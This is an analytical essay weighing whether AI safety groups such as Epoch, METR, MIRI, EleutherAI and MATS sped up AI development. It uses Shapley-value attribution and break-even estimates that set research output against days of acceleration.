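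Equal access would have been fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it wouldn't have satisfied people who worry about acceleration, because it would have given every developer the same target. Epoch's newer FrontierMath Erdos is a public collection of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch AI expects the solutions to get into training data eventually and proposes leaving out of a model's score any problems solved before its training ended. That protects the accuracy of the scores but doesn't stop anyone from using the problems to build a better model, and Epoch doesn't claim that it should.

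### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aims to make it possible to automate all work. Epoch says a total of four employees left for Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents attempt the tasks of a job and get a score. Developers can use these environments both to test agents and to train them, with the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Mechanize's purpose was to help developers build more capable AI, which is a possible side effect of Epoch's benchmarks.

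The announcement angered many people in effective altruism, and one of them publicly called Barnett a traitor. Critics thought money meant for AI safety had paid for the founders' training and reputation. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.3 million before that month, according to Epoch's list. Critics also feared that Mechanize would reuse benchmarks Epoch had built with donors' money.

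Barnett denied this. He said that Mechanize was separately funded and didn't plan to make meaningful use of anything from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had never mentioned slowing AI down, and he thought it absurd that an employee should be bound forever by the opinions of a former employer's donors. A critic found "meaningful" too vague to settle the matter. But the burden of proof was on the critics, and nobody produced evidence that Mechanize had taken Epoch's data.

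A better argument against the founders holds even if they broke no promise. Forecasting groups benefit from hiring people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because a staff of worried people may all make the same mistakes. But if the doubters use what they learn there to speed up AI, donors will be less willing to fund such groups, and worried researchers will share less with them. One forum user compared the move to a lawyer training at an environmental charity and then joining a logging company. The comparison would be fairer if Epoch had been an advocacy group. Barnett had argued for years on the same public forum that faster AI would probably be good for the world, so donors who objected could have found out.

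Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied in *What is Epoch?* that Epoch isn't a company incubator and that staff naturally move on. He noted that Marius Hobbhahn had also left Epoch, to start Apollo Research. He added that Epoch might sell departing employees the right to use work they did there for a fair price. His position is consistent, but it implies that anyone who credits Epoch for Apollo should probably also give it some blame for Mechanize.

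It is hard to say how much Mechanize has sped up AI. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was working with Anthropic on training environments, so it had at least one important customer. The same report described many companies selling similar products, some of them much larger. Without Mechanize, Anthropic could have bought environments elsewhere or built its own. Epoch's part is smaller still, because the founders might have started the company without ever working at Epoch, though perhaps they would have had less credibility and more trouble raising money.

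### An organization that doesn't promise to slow AI

Epoch can reply that it never promised to slow AI down. When it was founded in 2022, Epoch said it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, in close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and others. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* now describes the goal as a better public understanding of the technology, "neutral to any specific agenda". Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world. It accepts projects that speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public. Sevilla has said he personally favours faster development, while stressing that his staff disagree with each other.

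Outsiders have often seen Epoch differently. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) called it an AI governance institution, and critics of Mechanize called it a safety organization. Epoch had encouraged that impression a little by raising money and recruiting on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers would assume that a group working on AI was worried about its risks.

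Richard Ngo's complaint about people who bring about the opposite of what they intended therefore doesn't fit Epoch very well, because an organization that is neutral about the pace of AI doesn't contradict its aims by changing that pace. But its neutrality doesn't change a count of effects, since a month of acceleration is the same whatever the organization's mission. Nor does neutrality excuse the secrecy over FrontierMath, which left the public unable to judge a famous score. By Epoch's own standard, that secrecy was a worse failure than helping OpenAI.

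Epoch AI's main donor, Open Philanthropy, seems satisfied. It gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and has given about $26 million since, most of it in October 2026. Epoch also earns money from clients with a direct interest in AI's growth, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund firm Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia Capital. It invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Epoch says that gains from the shares would give it more to spend when its work matters most, but the shares also give a neutral organization a modest financial reason to hope that AI does well.

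### METR's time horizon

METR is much more openly worried about AI than Epoch is, so the charge that it accelerates AI development would hurt it more. It tests models before their release and publishes the most widely quoted measure of how fast AI agents are improving.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It paid skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results, which showed success becoming less likely as tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes is

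1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in five minutes, but it fails half the time. An employer who needs 80% reliability would have to give the model in this example tasks that take a person 15 minutes or less.

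METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. At that rate, reaching a 40-hour working week would take 5.3 doublings, or a little over three years. This calculation is easy, which helps explain why the chart spread so widely but also makes the measure look more exact than it is. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but gave a range of 6 to 98 hours, because it was running out of sufficiently hard tasks.

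Labs, investors and people who want AI slowed down have all used the chart. OpenAI published METR's estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, in the model's launch document. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia used the doubling trend to urge founders to build companies around agents that can do long tasks. The AI Futures Project, which wants superintelligence delayed, had extended the same trend in *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI could get out of control. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of scientists writes for governments, has also presented the trend.

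None of this shows that a lab trained on METR's tasks. METR keeps most of the longer ones private, though a company whose model is tested on its own servers could in principle look at them. Even before the chart existed, labs had good reasons to want agents that can work on long tasks, since customers pay for them. A researcher could test whether the chart changed labs' priorities by looking for internal plans that set a time horizon as a goal, but no such plan is public.

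The effect on investment is more plausible, though probably small. If METR's chart raised investment by, for illustration, 0.1%, Paul Christiano's figures from his argument with Oliver Habryka about ChatGPT imply an acceleration of 3 to 17 hours, and Habryka's imply one to six days. Sequoia already believed in AI before METR published anything, and investors could also see the labs' revenue growing rapidly.

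METR has mostly replied to people who misread the chart. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the chart, wrote that much of the criticism was a fair response to these misreadings, and that the time horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone. These corrections may also reduce some investors' enthusiasm, but they don't address the charge of acceleration.

In 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, which he ran, Christiano argued that sharing information about what language models can do reduces the risk from AI on balance, even if it attracts more investment. He thought developers would find out anyway what their models could do, and that it was safer for everyone else to find out early than to be surprised later by a sudden jump. This is close to the overhang argument that Ngo rejects, but it doesn't depend on it entirely, because legislators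 can't respond to progress they haven't heard of, whether or not a later jump is coming.

The strength of the defence depends on who acts on the information. An investor can respond to a new point on METR's chart within days, while a legislature may take years. By the end of 2026, investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and none of the three main proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier models had become law. But the government would need some measure of progress to decide when to slow AI down, which the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want it to be able to do.

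## How the cases differ and how to divide responsibility

Publishing a model and introducing two guests at a conference can both speed up AI, but the introduction has an effect only if other people act on it. The table compares the six cases on this and other points. Its third column gives the number of decisions other people had to make before the act could speed up AI or mislead anyone.

| Case | Channel of harm | Later decisions by others | Who took the decisive one | Replaceability | Evidence |
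|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute and DeepMind | Introduction to an investor | 3 | Founders Fund | High for the introduction, lower for the Summit | Participants' memories, mostly through a biographer |
| Donors to OpenAI and Anthropic | Money and endorsement | 1 | The labs' leaders | High for the OpenAI grant, low for FTX's investment | Good on amounts, poor on effects |
| EleutherAI | Open models and training data | 1 | EleutherAI for the release, users for any misuse | High within about six months | Good |
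| Training on human feedback | A technique that improved products | 2 | OpenAI, by launching ChatGPT | Medium | Good on its use, guesses about its effect |
| METR and Apollo | Credibility for launches | 2 | The company | High with the public, lower with specialists | One misleading statement to senators |
| Epoch's and METR's measurements | Targets for developers | 1 | The developer | High | Good on Epoch's contract, none on training |

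The counts are rough because the decisions could be split into smaller steps. For DeepMind, they cover Founders Fund's investment, Google's purchase, and Musk and Altman's decision to start a rival. The number of decisions matters because each could have gone the other way. If three decisions each have an 80% chance of going ahead once the earlier ones have, all three happen only about half the time. So a person making an introduction in 2010 had less reason to expect harm than a group putting a model on a public website.

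On these criteria, FTX's investment in Anthropic is the basis for the strongest charge of acceleration, because few others would have provided the money. But Bankman-Fried ran a cryptocurrency exchange, not a safety nonprofit, and the investment did harm only if the world would be safer without Anthropic.

### Dividing up one lab

Courts often start with the but-for test, which treats an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a new lab needed three things: someone to introduce the founders to an investor, the investor's money, and the founders' work. If any one had been missing, there would be no lab, so under the test each of the three parties is 100% responsible, for a total of 300%.

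Holding each contributor fully responsible may be acceptable for moral blame, since a robber and a getaway driver can both be fully guilty of the same robbery. It doesn't work for subtracting an organization's harm from its good, because three critics could each count the same lab's full harm against a different organization.

*Shapley values* (2019), an essay about sharing credit among charities, describes the same problem with donations. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Each can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without their gift, so together they claim 30 units. The essay recommends the Shapley value, a formula from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average the results over every possible order. If there are n parties and v(S)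 is the harm that a group S would do by itself, party i's share is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of parties in it.

Three parties can arrive in six orders. In the example, the lab doesn't exist until the last party arrives. Each party is last in two of the orders, so each gets a third. The shares always add up to the total, which is also why *Shapley values an introductory example*, a shorter guide that uses a card game, recommends the method.

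The Shapley value assigns the same shares regardless of the order in which events happened. If a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use, and a charity then sends out reminders, the charity may seem to deserve credit for every extra vaccination, though the government would seem to deserve it if the charity had been ready first. Because the order doesn't affect the shares, a critic of the Singularity Institute cannot increase its share by treating Thiel's money as just waiting for an introduction, and a defender cannot reduce it by treating the introduction as background to Thiel's decision.

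But few contributors are strictly necessary. Suppose the founders would have met the investor six months later anyway, and the lab has now existed for ten years, or 120 months. Whoever introduced them then caused six months of the lab's existence. The table gives each party's responsibility in months.

| Assumption and rule | Introducer | Investor | Founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lab without the introduction, but-for test | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
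| No lab without the introduction, Shapley value | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Same meeting six months later, but-for test | 6 | 120 | 120 | 246 |
| Same meeting six months later, Shapley value | 2 | 59 | 59 | 120 |

Critics and defenders would do better to argue about whether the meeting would have happened anyway than about which rule to use. The first question changes the introducer's responsibility by a factor of 20, and the second by a factor of three.

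For DeepMind, the first set of guessed probabilities gave an expected delay of nine and a half months without the institute. The Shapley value would assign the institute a third of that, or a little over three months. A passage from Mallaby's book, which Richard Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, suggests that these figures are too low. Mallaby interviewed Thiel and writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot", because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. Another guest at the Summit could have made the introduction but not that recommendation. This is a reason to prefer the more pessimistic guess of fifteen months, which makes the institute's share about five months. Nosek had his own reasons to invest, though, so the recommendation may not have been decisive.

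### When someone else would have done it

The but-for test, which exaggerates responsibility when people need each other, can also assign none at all when they could replace each other. In another example from *Shapley values*, ten people publish copies of GPT-2, and the first copy causes all 10 million units of damage. If any one of them hadn't published, the other nine would still have caused the same damage, so the test holds nobody responsible. The Shapley value assigns each person responsibility for one million units.

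EleutherAI's defence has this form. It released GPT-J in June 2021, and Meta published a model of similar size six months later. If Meta would have published its model anyway, EleutherAI is responsible under the but-for test only for making such a model available six months early. People have now had a public model of that size for 66 months. The Shapley calculation averages what EleutherAI adds when it is counted before Meta (66 months) and after Meta (six months), which gives EleutherAI 36 months and leaves 30 for Meta.

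EleutherAI could have prevented six months of availability by holding back, not 36, so six was the relevant number when it was deciding whether to publish. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill arguing for this counterfactual measure. One critic of Shapley values thought they were of little use for choosing what to fund, and that donors should estimate counterfactuals better instead. But the critic allowed that Shapley values might help in judging a track record. For that purpose, 36 months reasonably reflects that EleutherAI and Meta did roughly the same thing.

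It also matters who would have acted instead. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by saying that someone else would release something similar. In *What just happened?* he points out that the most likely rivals were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment, and that they were making the same excuse. If two such teams could each have launched the product, neither could have stopped it alone, but together they could have prevented or delayed it. Ngo calls this reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope", because people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a large part of its cause. He advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, since others may copy them or reason in the same way.

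*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, doubts that safety-minded people had the power to stop the race. They never persuaded Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab. By July 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and a year later Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, had caught up with OpenAI's o3. This is good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not have held back the field by themselves in 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2022, because ChatGPT's success gave Meta and others a reason to spend heavily on language models.

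### What the formula leaves out

A funder's share of the money is a poor substitute for its share of the responsibility. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticizes charity assessments for assuming that benefits and harms grow smoothly with the size of an effort. If a lab needs a certain amount to survive, a smaller sum may achieve almost nothing.

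OpenAI's early donations, for example, can be divided into $45 million from Musk, $30 million from Open Philanthropy and $60 million from everyone else, treated as one donor. If OpenAI needed $110 million to keep going until 2019, all three donors were necessary and Open Philanthropy's share of the responsibility is a third. If it needed $100 million, Musk and the others had already supplied enough, and Open Philanthropy could not have made up for the loss of either, so its share is zero. If it needed $90 million, Open Philanthropy could have replaced Musk, and its share is a sixth. Open Philanthropy supplied 22% of the money in every case. Nobody knows how much OpenAI needed, so none of these shares is reliable.

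The results also depend on how many parties are counted. If DeepMind's three founders count separately, the lab had five necessary contributors instead of three, and the introducer's share falls from a third to a fifth. In the vaccination example, *Shapley values* finds that the charity's credit falls from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when the government is split into ten agencies. An organization can therefore reduce its share of the blame by naming more participants, without changing its conduct.

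Even so, the formula is useful for the charge against evaluators. Suppose an official drops a testing requirement because a company can name a respected outside evaluator, and either METR or Apollo would have been enough. Setting aside the official's own share, only the company is responsible under the but-for test. Under the Shapley value, the company bears two-thirds of the responsibility and each evaluator a sixth. If a third evaluator would have done just as well, the company's share rises to three-quarters and each evaluator's falls to a twelfth. The company's share is largest because only the company could not have been replaced. To apply this division to a real case, critics would still need to find an official who dropped a requirement for this reason.

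Neither rule accounts for what people knew or intended. Many people would blame EleutherAI less for GPT-4chan because Yannic Kilcher freely chose to train a model on abuse. Someone else's free choice is a weaker excuse when it was easy to predict. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so Epoch could hardly have been surprised when OpenAI promoted a new model with its score on the test. Ngo holds Musk and Altman strongly culpable for how they founded OpenAI, but he directs more criticism at safety researchers because he thinks they are more likely to learn from it.

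### Counting benefits as broadly as harms

The same problems arise in assigning credit. In 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many people in safety research and policy would do more good by bringing others into the field. One commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of field-building, and that if they count, field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date". The commenter added that it wasn't clear whether they should count.

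Oliver Habryka answered that anyone who traces harms that far must trace benefits equally far. Field-building has produced a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them to understand what is going on. He thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative.

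Bergal agreed with much of this but leaned more towards thinking the net effect was positive. She doubted that field-building had made the labs arrive much earlier, or that a slower world would have used the extra time well. She thought that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. Her argument differs from Habryka's because it lowers the estimate of harm instead of adding to the benefits.

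Habryka's rule excludes the common trick of crediting field-building with every safety researcher while treating the labs as somebody else's doing. But it doesn't determine whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose field-building's direct effects, such as courses and conferences, do 3 units of good and 1 of harm, while its remote effects, including the labs and the wider safety movement, do another 12 units of good and 19 of harm. Counting only direct effects gives a total of +2 and counting everything gives −5, even though both methods treat good and harm alike.

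Equal treatment doesn't require equal shares, either. Suppose that the labs did 20 units of harm and the safety movement did 10 units of good. If field-building was responsible for the same fraction of each, its total is negative whatever the fraction. But if it was responsible for 10% of the labs and 60% of the movement, the total is

0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +4.

A defender can reasonably argue for such a gap, because many people wanted to build powerful AI and few wanted to pay for safety work. The gap was probably smaller than it looks, since ChatGPT would have worried some people even without a movement. The dispute is again about what would have happened otherwise, and we can't settle it with Habryka's rule.

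The same test applies to Bergal's own evidence. Her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% named something the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. She warns that the respondents weren't a representative sample, and that they may have thought of her team's grantees because her team was asking. The respondents also included employees of AI labs, so some of these careers may have helped make models more capable.

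Marius Hobbhahn told her that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a training programme her team has funded. He also credited people who had encouraged him early on, personal grants, people he met in the San Francisco area, and Apollo's first donors. If all five were necessary, each gets full credit under the but-for test, for a total of 500% before counting Hobbhahn. With him included, the Shapley value gives each a sixth. A funder that claims full credit for Apollo because its support was necessary should also accept full responsibility for any lab that needed its support to exist.

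A total for the entire field is of limited use. Habryka thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. For him, the main question is whether it puts people in positions that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power, or in positions that reward them for helping others understand the situation accurately. Bergal also prefers to judge particular programmes, and lists other ways they can do harm, such as misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience or empowering people who make the field worse. She believes that the good has clearly outweighed such harms, even including what Bankman-Fried did. Someone who judges programmes separately could regret the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and still fund a university reading group today.

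### Good decisions and bad outcomes

Everything so far concerns outcomes, which can be terrible even if the decision was sensible. Schmied quotes Karnofsky's remark about a person who does excellent safety work but annoys someone important, and so perhaps is the reason everyone dies. Under the but-for test, that person would be responsible for human extinction, though few people would consider annoying someone nearly so serious a decision.

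Luck also makes a short record hard to interpret. If a donor makes ten independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least half of them do harm. So a few bad results don't prove that the donor has bad judgement, though they are evidence of it if the donor could have foreseen the harm.

The cases differ in what people could have known at the time. In 2010 Yudkowsky was helping two men who wanted to build something he already feared. He could foresee the kind of harm, but could hardly have foreseen how big the company would become. Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 what kind of work OpenAI did, so leaving acceleration out of its public reasons was a fault even at the time. Epoch's decision not to tell its mathematicians about OpenAI looks worst by this standard, because Epoch could have seen that some of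 them would object without making any forecast about AI.

The researchers who developed training on human feedback are harder to judge. When they began in 2017, nobody could have predicted ChatGPT in any detail. Ngo, who was at OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could search the web, as partly an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT. Schulman's argument was reasonable, but it also suited a company that wanted a better product.

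Ngo suspects that much of this reasoning was rationalization. Some safety researchers defended language models as a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, and then researchers at all three leading labs applied reinforcement learning to language models. He takes this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. It is some evidence, but a person could sincerely believe that adding a little reinforcement learning at the end of training is much safer than training a system with reinforcement learning alone.

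One reader of Ngo's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and any warning about AGI was bound to make some people want to build it. If so, the community may have had no realistic way to do much better, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* gives an example of what realism might require. If winning a dispute inside a lab takes half the staff and only 5% share the concern, recruiting more allies makes more sense than starting the fight. This reasoning excuses people for failing to stop a lab but not for helping it, since a person needs no allies to turn down a job or withhold a grant.

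Restraint of that kind rarely shows up in a track record. Another researcher replied to Ngo that at a retreat in early 2023 his group had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of these ideas and went on with its theoretical work, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The researcher thought the group might have become larger and more famous if it had pursued the ideas. Outsiders can't check what the group held back, but if he is right, judging organizations by their visible harms and papers is unfair to the most careful ones.

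Ngo proposes that people state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so publicly if those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company started to push the frontier. Such statements would also make decisions easier to judge later, because a critic could compare the outcome with the written reasons instead of guessing at motives.

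### After a change of aims

Several of these organizations have changed their goals since the alleged harm. MIRI, which once hoped to build superintelligence, now campaigns against it, and EleutherAI now works on making open models safer.

A change of aims doesn't undo an organization's earlier effects. If Yudkowsky's recommendation brought DeepMind forward by a year, it did so whatever MIRI believes today. A historian adding up harms should therefore count the 2010 introduction in full. But the old record is less useful for predicting what the organization will do next, especially if other people now run it, so a donor considering a grant to MIRI in 2026 should care more about its recent campaigns.

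An organization also can't take credit for its early years while disowning the blame. MIRI's long record of warnings is part of why people listen to it now, and it built that record at the same conferences where it helped DeepMind find funding. Open Philanthropy likewise keeps both the credit and the blame under its new name.

It can be hard to tell when an organization changed its aims, or whether it did. One of Ngo's readers claims that by 2010 Yudkowsky had turned away from speeding up AI but the Singularity Institute as a whole had not. If that is right, the introduction to Thiel contradicted his aims more than the institute's. Wei Dai believes that around 2016 MIRI still hoped to build its own AGI. He has found no clear retraction of its earlier plan from that time, and says a former employee told him after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt. Ngo asked for a source and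 argued that the plan was fairly safe anyway, because it began with understanding the theory instead of spending heavily on systems nobody understood.

A dated public statement from MIRI could have prevented this dispute. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on his work with human feedback, though he finds it defensive, and complains that Yudkowsky and Karnofsky have written nothing comparable. Ngo also admitted that he once downvoted a forum post critical of AGI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, where he later worked. The drawback of such admissions is that they give critics something to quote. One critic of Epoch felt bad about singling it out when it had been unusually open about its motives, and wondered whether other groups had the same motives and were hiding them.

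## Setting harms against research output

To call an organization net negative, a critic first has to express its research and its harms in the same unit, because a week of accelerated AI capabilities can't be subtracted from a list of papers.

The Center for AI Safety compares training programmes and events using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool) by a research scientist of standard ability. Other people's years count for more or less, depending on their experience, their ability and the relevance of their topic. But the unit measures only research, so it assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists and subtracts nothing when a programme speeds up AI.

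Harms and research output can both be measured in days of progress by the whole safety field. Research adds to that progress, while acceleration reduces it, because if dangerous AI arrives a day sooner, everyone working on safety has one day less. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used the same reasoning in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) to urge many alignment researchers to work on delaying AI, since a year's delay would give the entire field another year.

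### A break-even point of seven days

As an illustration, suppose that the field has 1,000 equally productive researchers. An organization employs 20 of them, and nobody would have done their work otherwise. In a year they do 2% of the field's research, which would take the whole field

0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days.

If delaying dangerous AI is valuable only for the research done in the extra time, the organization's year is net negative once its spillovers bring dangerous AI forward by more than about seven days. Paul Christiano guessed that his own work had brought it forward by a few days, which by this measure would cancel about half a year of the organization's research.

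More generally, the break-even point in days is

365 × (n / N) × q × r,

where n is the organization's number of researchers, N is the number in the field, q is their productivity compared with the field's average, and r is the share of their work that nobody else would have done.

| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 days |
| The organization's researchers are three times as productive as average | 22 days |
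| The field has 300 researchers | 24 days |
| The field has 2,000 researchers | 3.7 days |
| Others would have done half the work anyway | 3.7 days |

The two field sizes are rough estimates for different years. In a 2022 reply to Larsen and colleagues, a forum user, Linch, recalled a figure of about 300 alignment researchers. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a discussion from April 2026, gives about 2,000 people, though it covers more kinds of safety work. An organization of 20 is therefore a much smaller part of the field than it once was, and a smaller acceleration of capabilities would be enough to cancel out its safety work.

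Productivity is harder to estimate than field size. Larsen and colleagues think the best alignment researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose ten of the field's 1,000 people are each 50 times as productive as any of the others. An organization of 20 ordinary researchers then breaks even at about five days. Replacing one of them with one of the ten raises the break-even point to about 17 days. Counting staff or papers would miss nearly all of that difference.

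Converting research years into days of progress also helps check generous estimates. The Center for AI Safety calculated that a social event at a machine-learning conference, which cost $5,200, produced 150 quality-adjusted research years. In a field of 1,000 standard researchers, that would be 55 days of progress. The Center calls its models a starting point and warns against taking the numbers out of context, but an organization could still use such estimates for a few events to excuse a great deal of capabilities acceleration.

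The formula also assumes that 2% more researchers produce 2% more progress. One alignment researcher has proposed a toy model in which they don't. In this model, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 can be done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years makes success impossible, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange. The researcher used the model to criticize colleagues who defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities.

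The numbers in that model are illustrative, and real projects are rarely so rigid. In a milder version, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. The organization's 20 people then add about 1% to the field's progress instead of 2%, and the break-even point falls to 3.7 days.

### What a day of delay is worth

Delay can be useful for more than research. *Slowing AI*, a forum post about the period shortly before dangerous AI, also lists time for governments to respond, for labs to pay the extra costs of safety, and for people in charge to form more accurate views. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project argues that a slower pace would ease problems such as governments having too little time to make policy, and recommends an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. If research accounts for only half the value of a delay,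 the organization in the example breaks even at 3.7 days, or at about 18 hours if research accounts for a tenth.

More time before AGI isn't always better. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AGI came after a medium wait than after a short one, and 55% to 90% more valuable than after a long one. A short wait increases the risk that a few people seize extreme power, and a long one gives authoritarian governments more influence. These estimates leave out how much people could reduce the risk of an AI takeover in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that a longer wait gives people who want AI to go well more time to build resources. Both papers compare arrival dates that are far apart, so they hardly help with estimating the value of a single week. Bostrom adds that a badly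 implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The choice of unit can even determine whether delay counts as good. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* values delay in money. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, a day's delay gives each of 10 billion people a 10% chance of living a day they would otherwise have lost. At the price GiveWell's charities pay to save lives, those days are worth about $0.5 billion, so seven days' delay would be worth hundreds of times the salaries of 20 researchers. But if successful superintelligence would have given another 1,000 years to each of the 170,000 or so people who die every day, the delay loses more than 50 times as many days of life as it saves. Measuring delay in research avoids this dispute only by assuming that safety takes priority.

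Larsen and colleagues expected time near the end to be especially valuable. By then the field would be larger, and researchers would understand the problem better and know what kind of system they had to make safe. With AI assistants, a year of research might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, valued research done a year later at 20% less, because people who enter a small subfield early can shape how it grows.

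Suppose dangerous AI is eight years away, the organization does its research now, and the days lost because of it come at the end. With the Center's discount, a day of research then is worth about a sixth as much as a day now, so the break-even point rises to about 44 days. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, the break-even point falls to 1.7 days. Changing this assumption therefore moves the break-even point by a factor of about 25, more than any change in the table.

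AI's large contribution to research at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the prediction about assistants was right. It also speeds up work on capabilities, so the valuable period may be short. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* guesses that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic route to AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. On that view, adding a month to a one-year period is worth almost four times as much as adding it to a four-year period.

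Some risk estimates also suggest that extra time is highly valuable. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the difference by 120 months gives a reduction of nearly 0.6 percentage points a month. This overstates the effect of time alone, because the safer plan also has far more political support.

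Acceleration may also be partly temporary. If a safety group publishes an improvement that other researchers would soon have found, those researchers have one fewer to find later, and AI may end up only slightly ahead of its original schedule. If half the acceleration lasts, the organization in the example can cause almost 15 days of it before its year becomes net negative. Catch-up can similarly reduce the benefit of a delay. *Slowing AI* notes that a temporary ban on the largest training runs would let weaker labs catch up with the leaders. The leaders would then have less room to pause when the danger was near, so an early delay could leave less time at the end.

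Research also has to reach the people who build AI. Larsen and colleagues gave each of several proposed safety measures about a 20% chance of use if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years. Cutting output to a fifth for this reason may be as appropriate for the research that everyone else does during a delay as for the organization's own. The two cuts then cancel out, unless labs are unusually likely to use the organization's work. If labs would adopt 60% of its work and only 20% of the field's, its break-even point triples to 22 days. Work that labs find easy to adopt may also be the most likely to improve their products.

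### Where MATS alumni went

An organization that trains researchers can count people instead of papers. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without one such programme, MATS. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, but only 46% (72 people) replied. MATS reports that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

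That 1.4% represents one person. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then removed two people who hadn't finished the programme in the relevant period and two who had answered late. In a comment, MATS calculated that including the two late answers would make it three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but called this figure misleading because other alumni had also answered late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping safety startups at an incubator, which isn't what people usually mean by capabilities work.

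Among the alumni who replied, 35 worked in alignment for each one who worked in capabilities, or about 12 if late answers are included. Neither ratio is reliable, because more than half the alumni didn't reply, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to.

Someone at MATS gave the later figure of about eight safety roles to one capabilities role in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter took it from data on alumni careers over time but didn't explain how MATS had classified the jobs. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS says 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If that is the safety side of the same ratio, about 10% work on capabilities.

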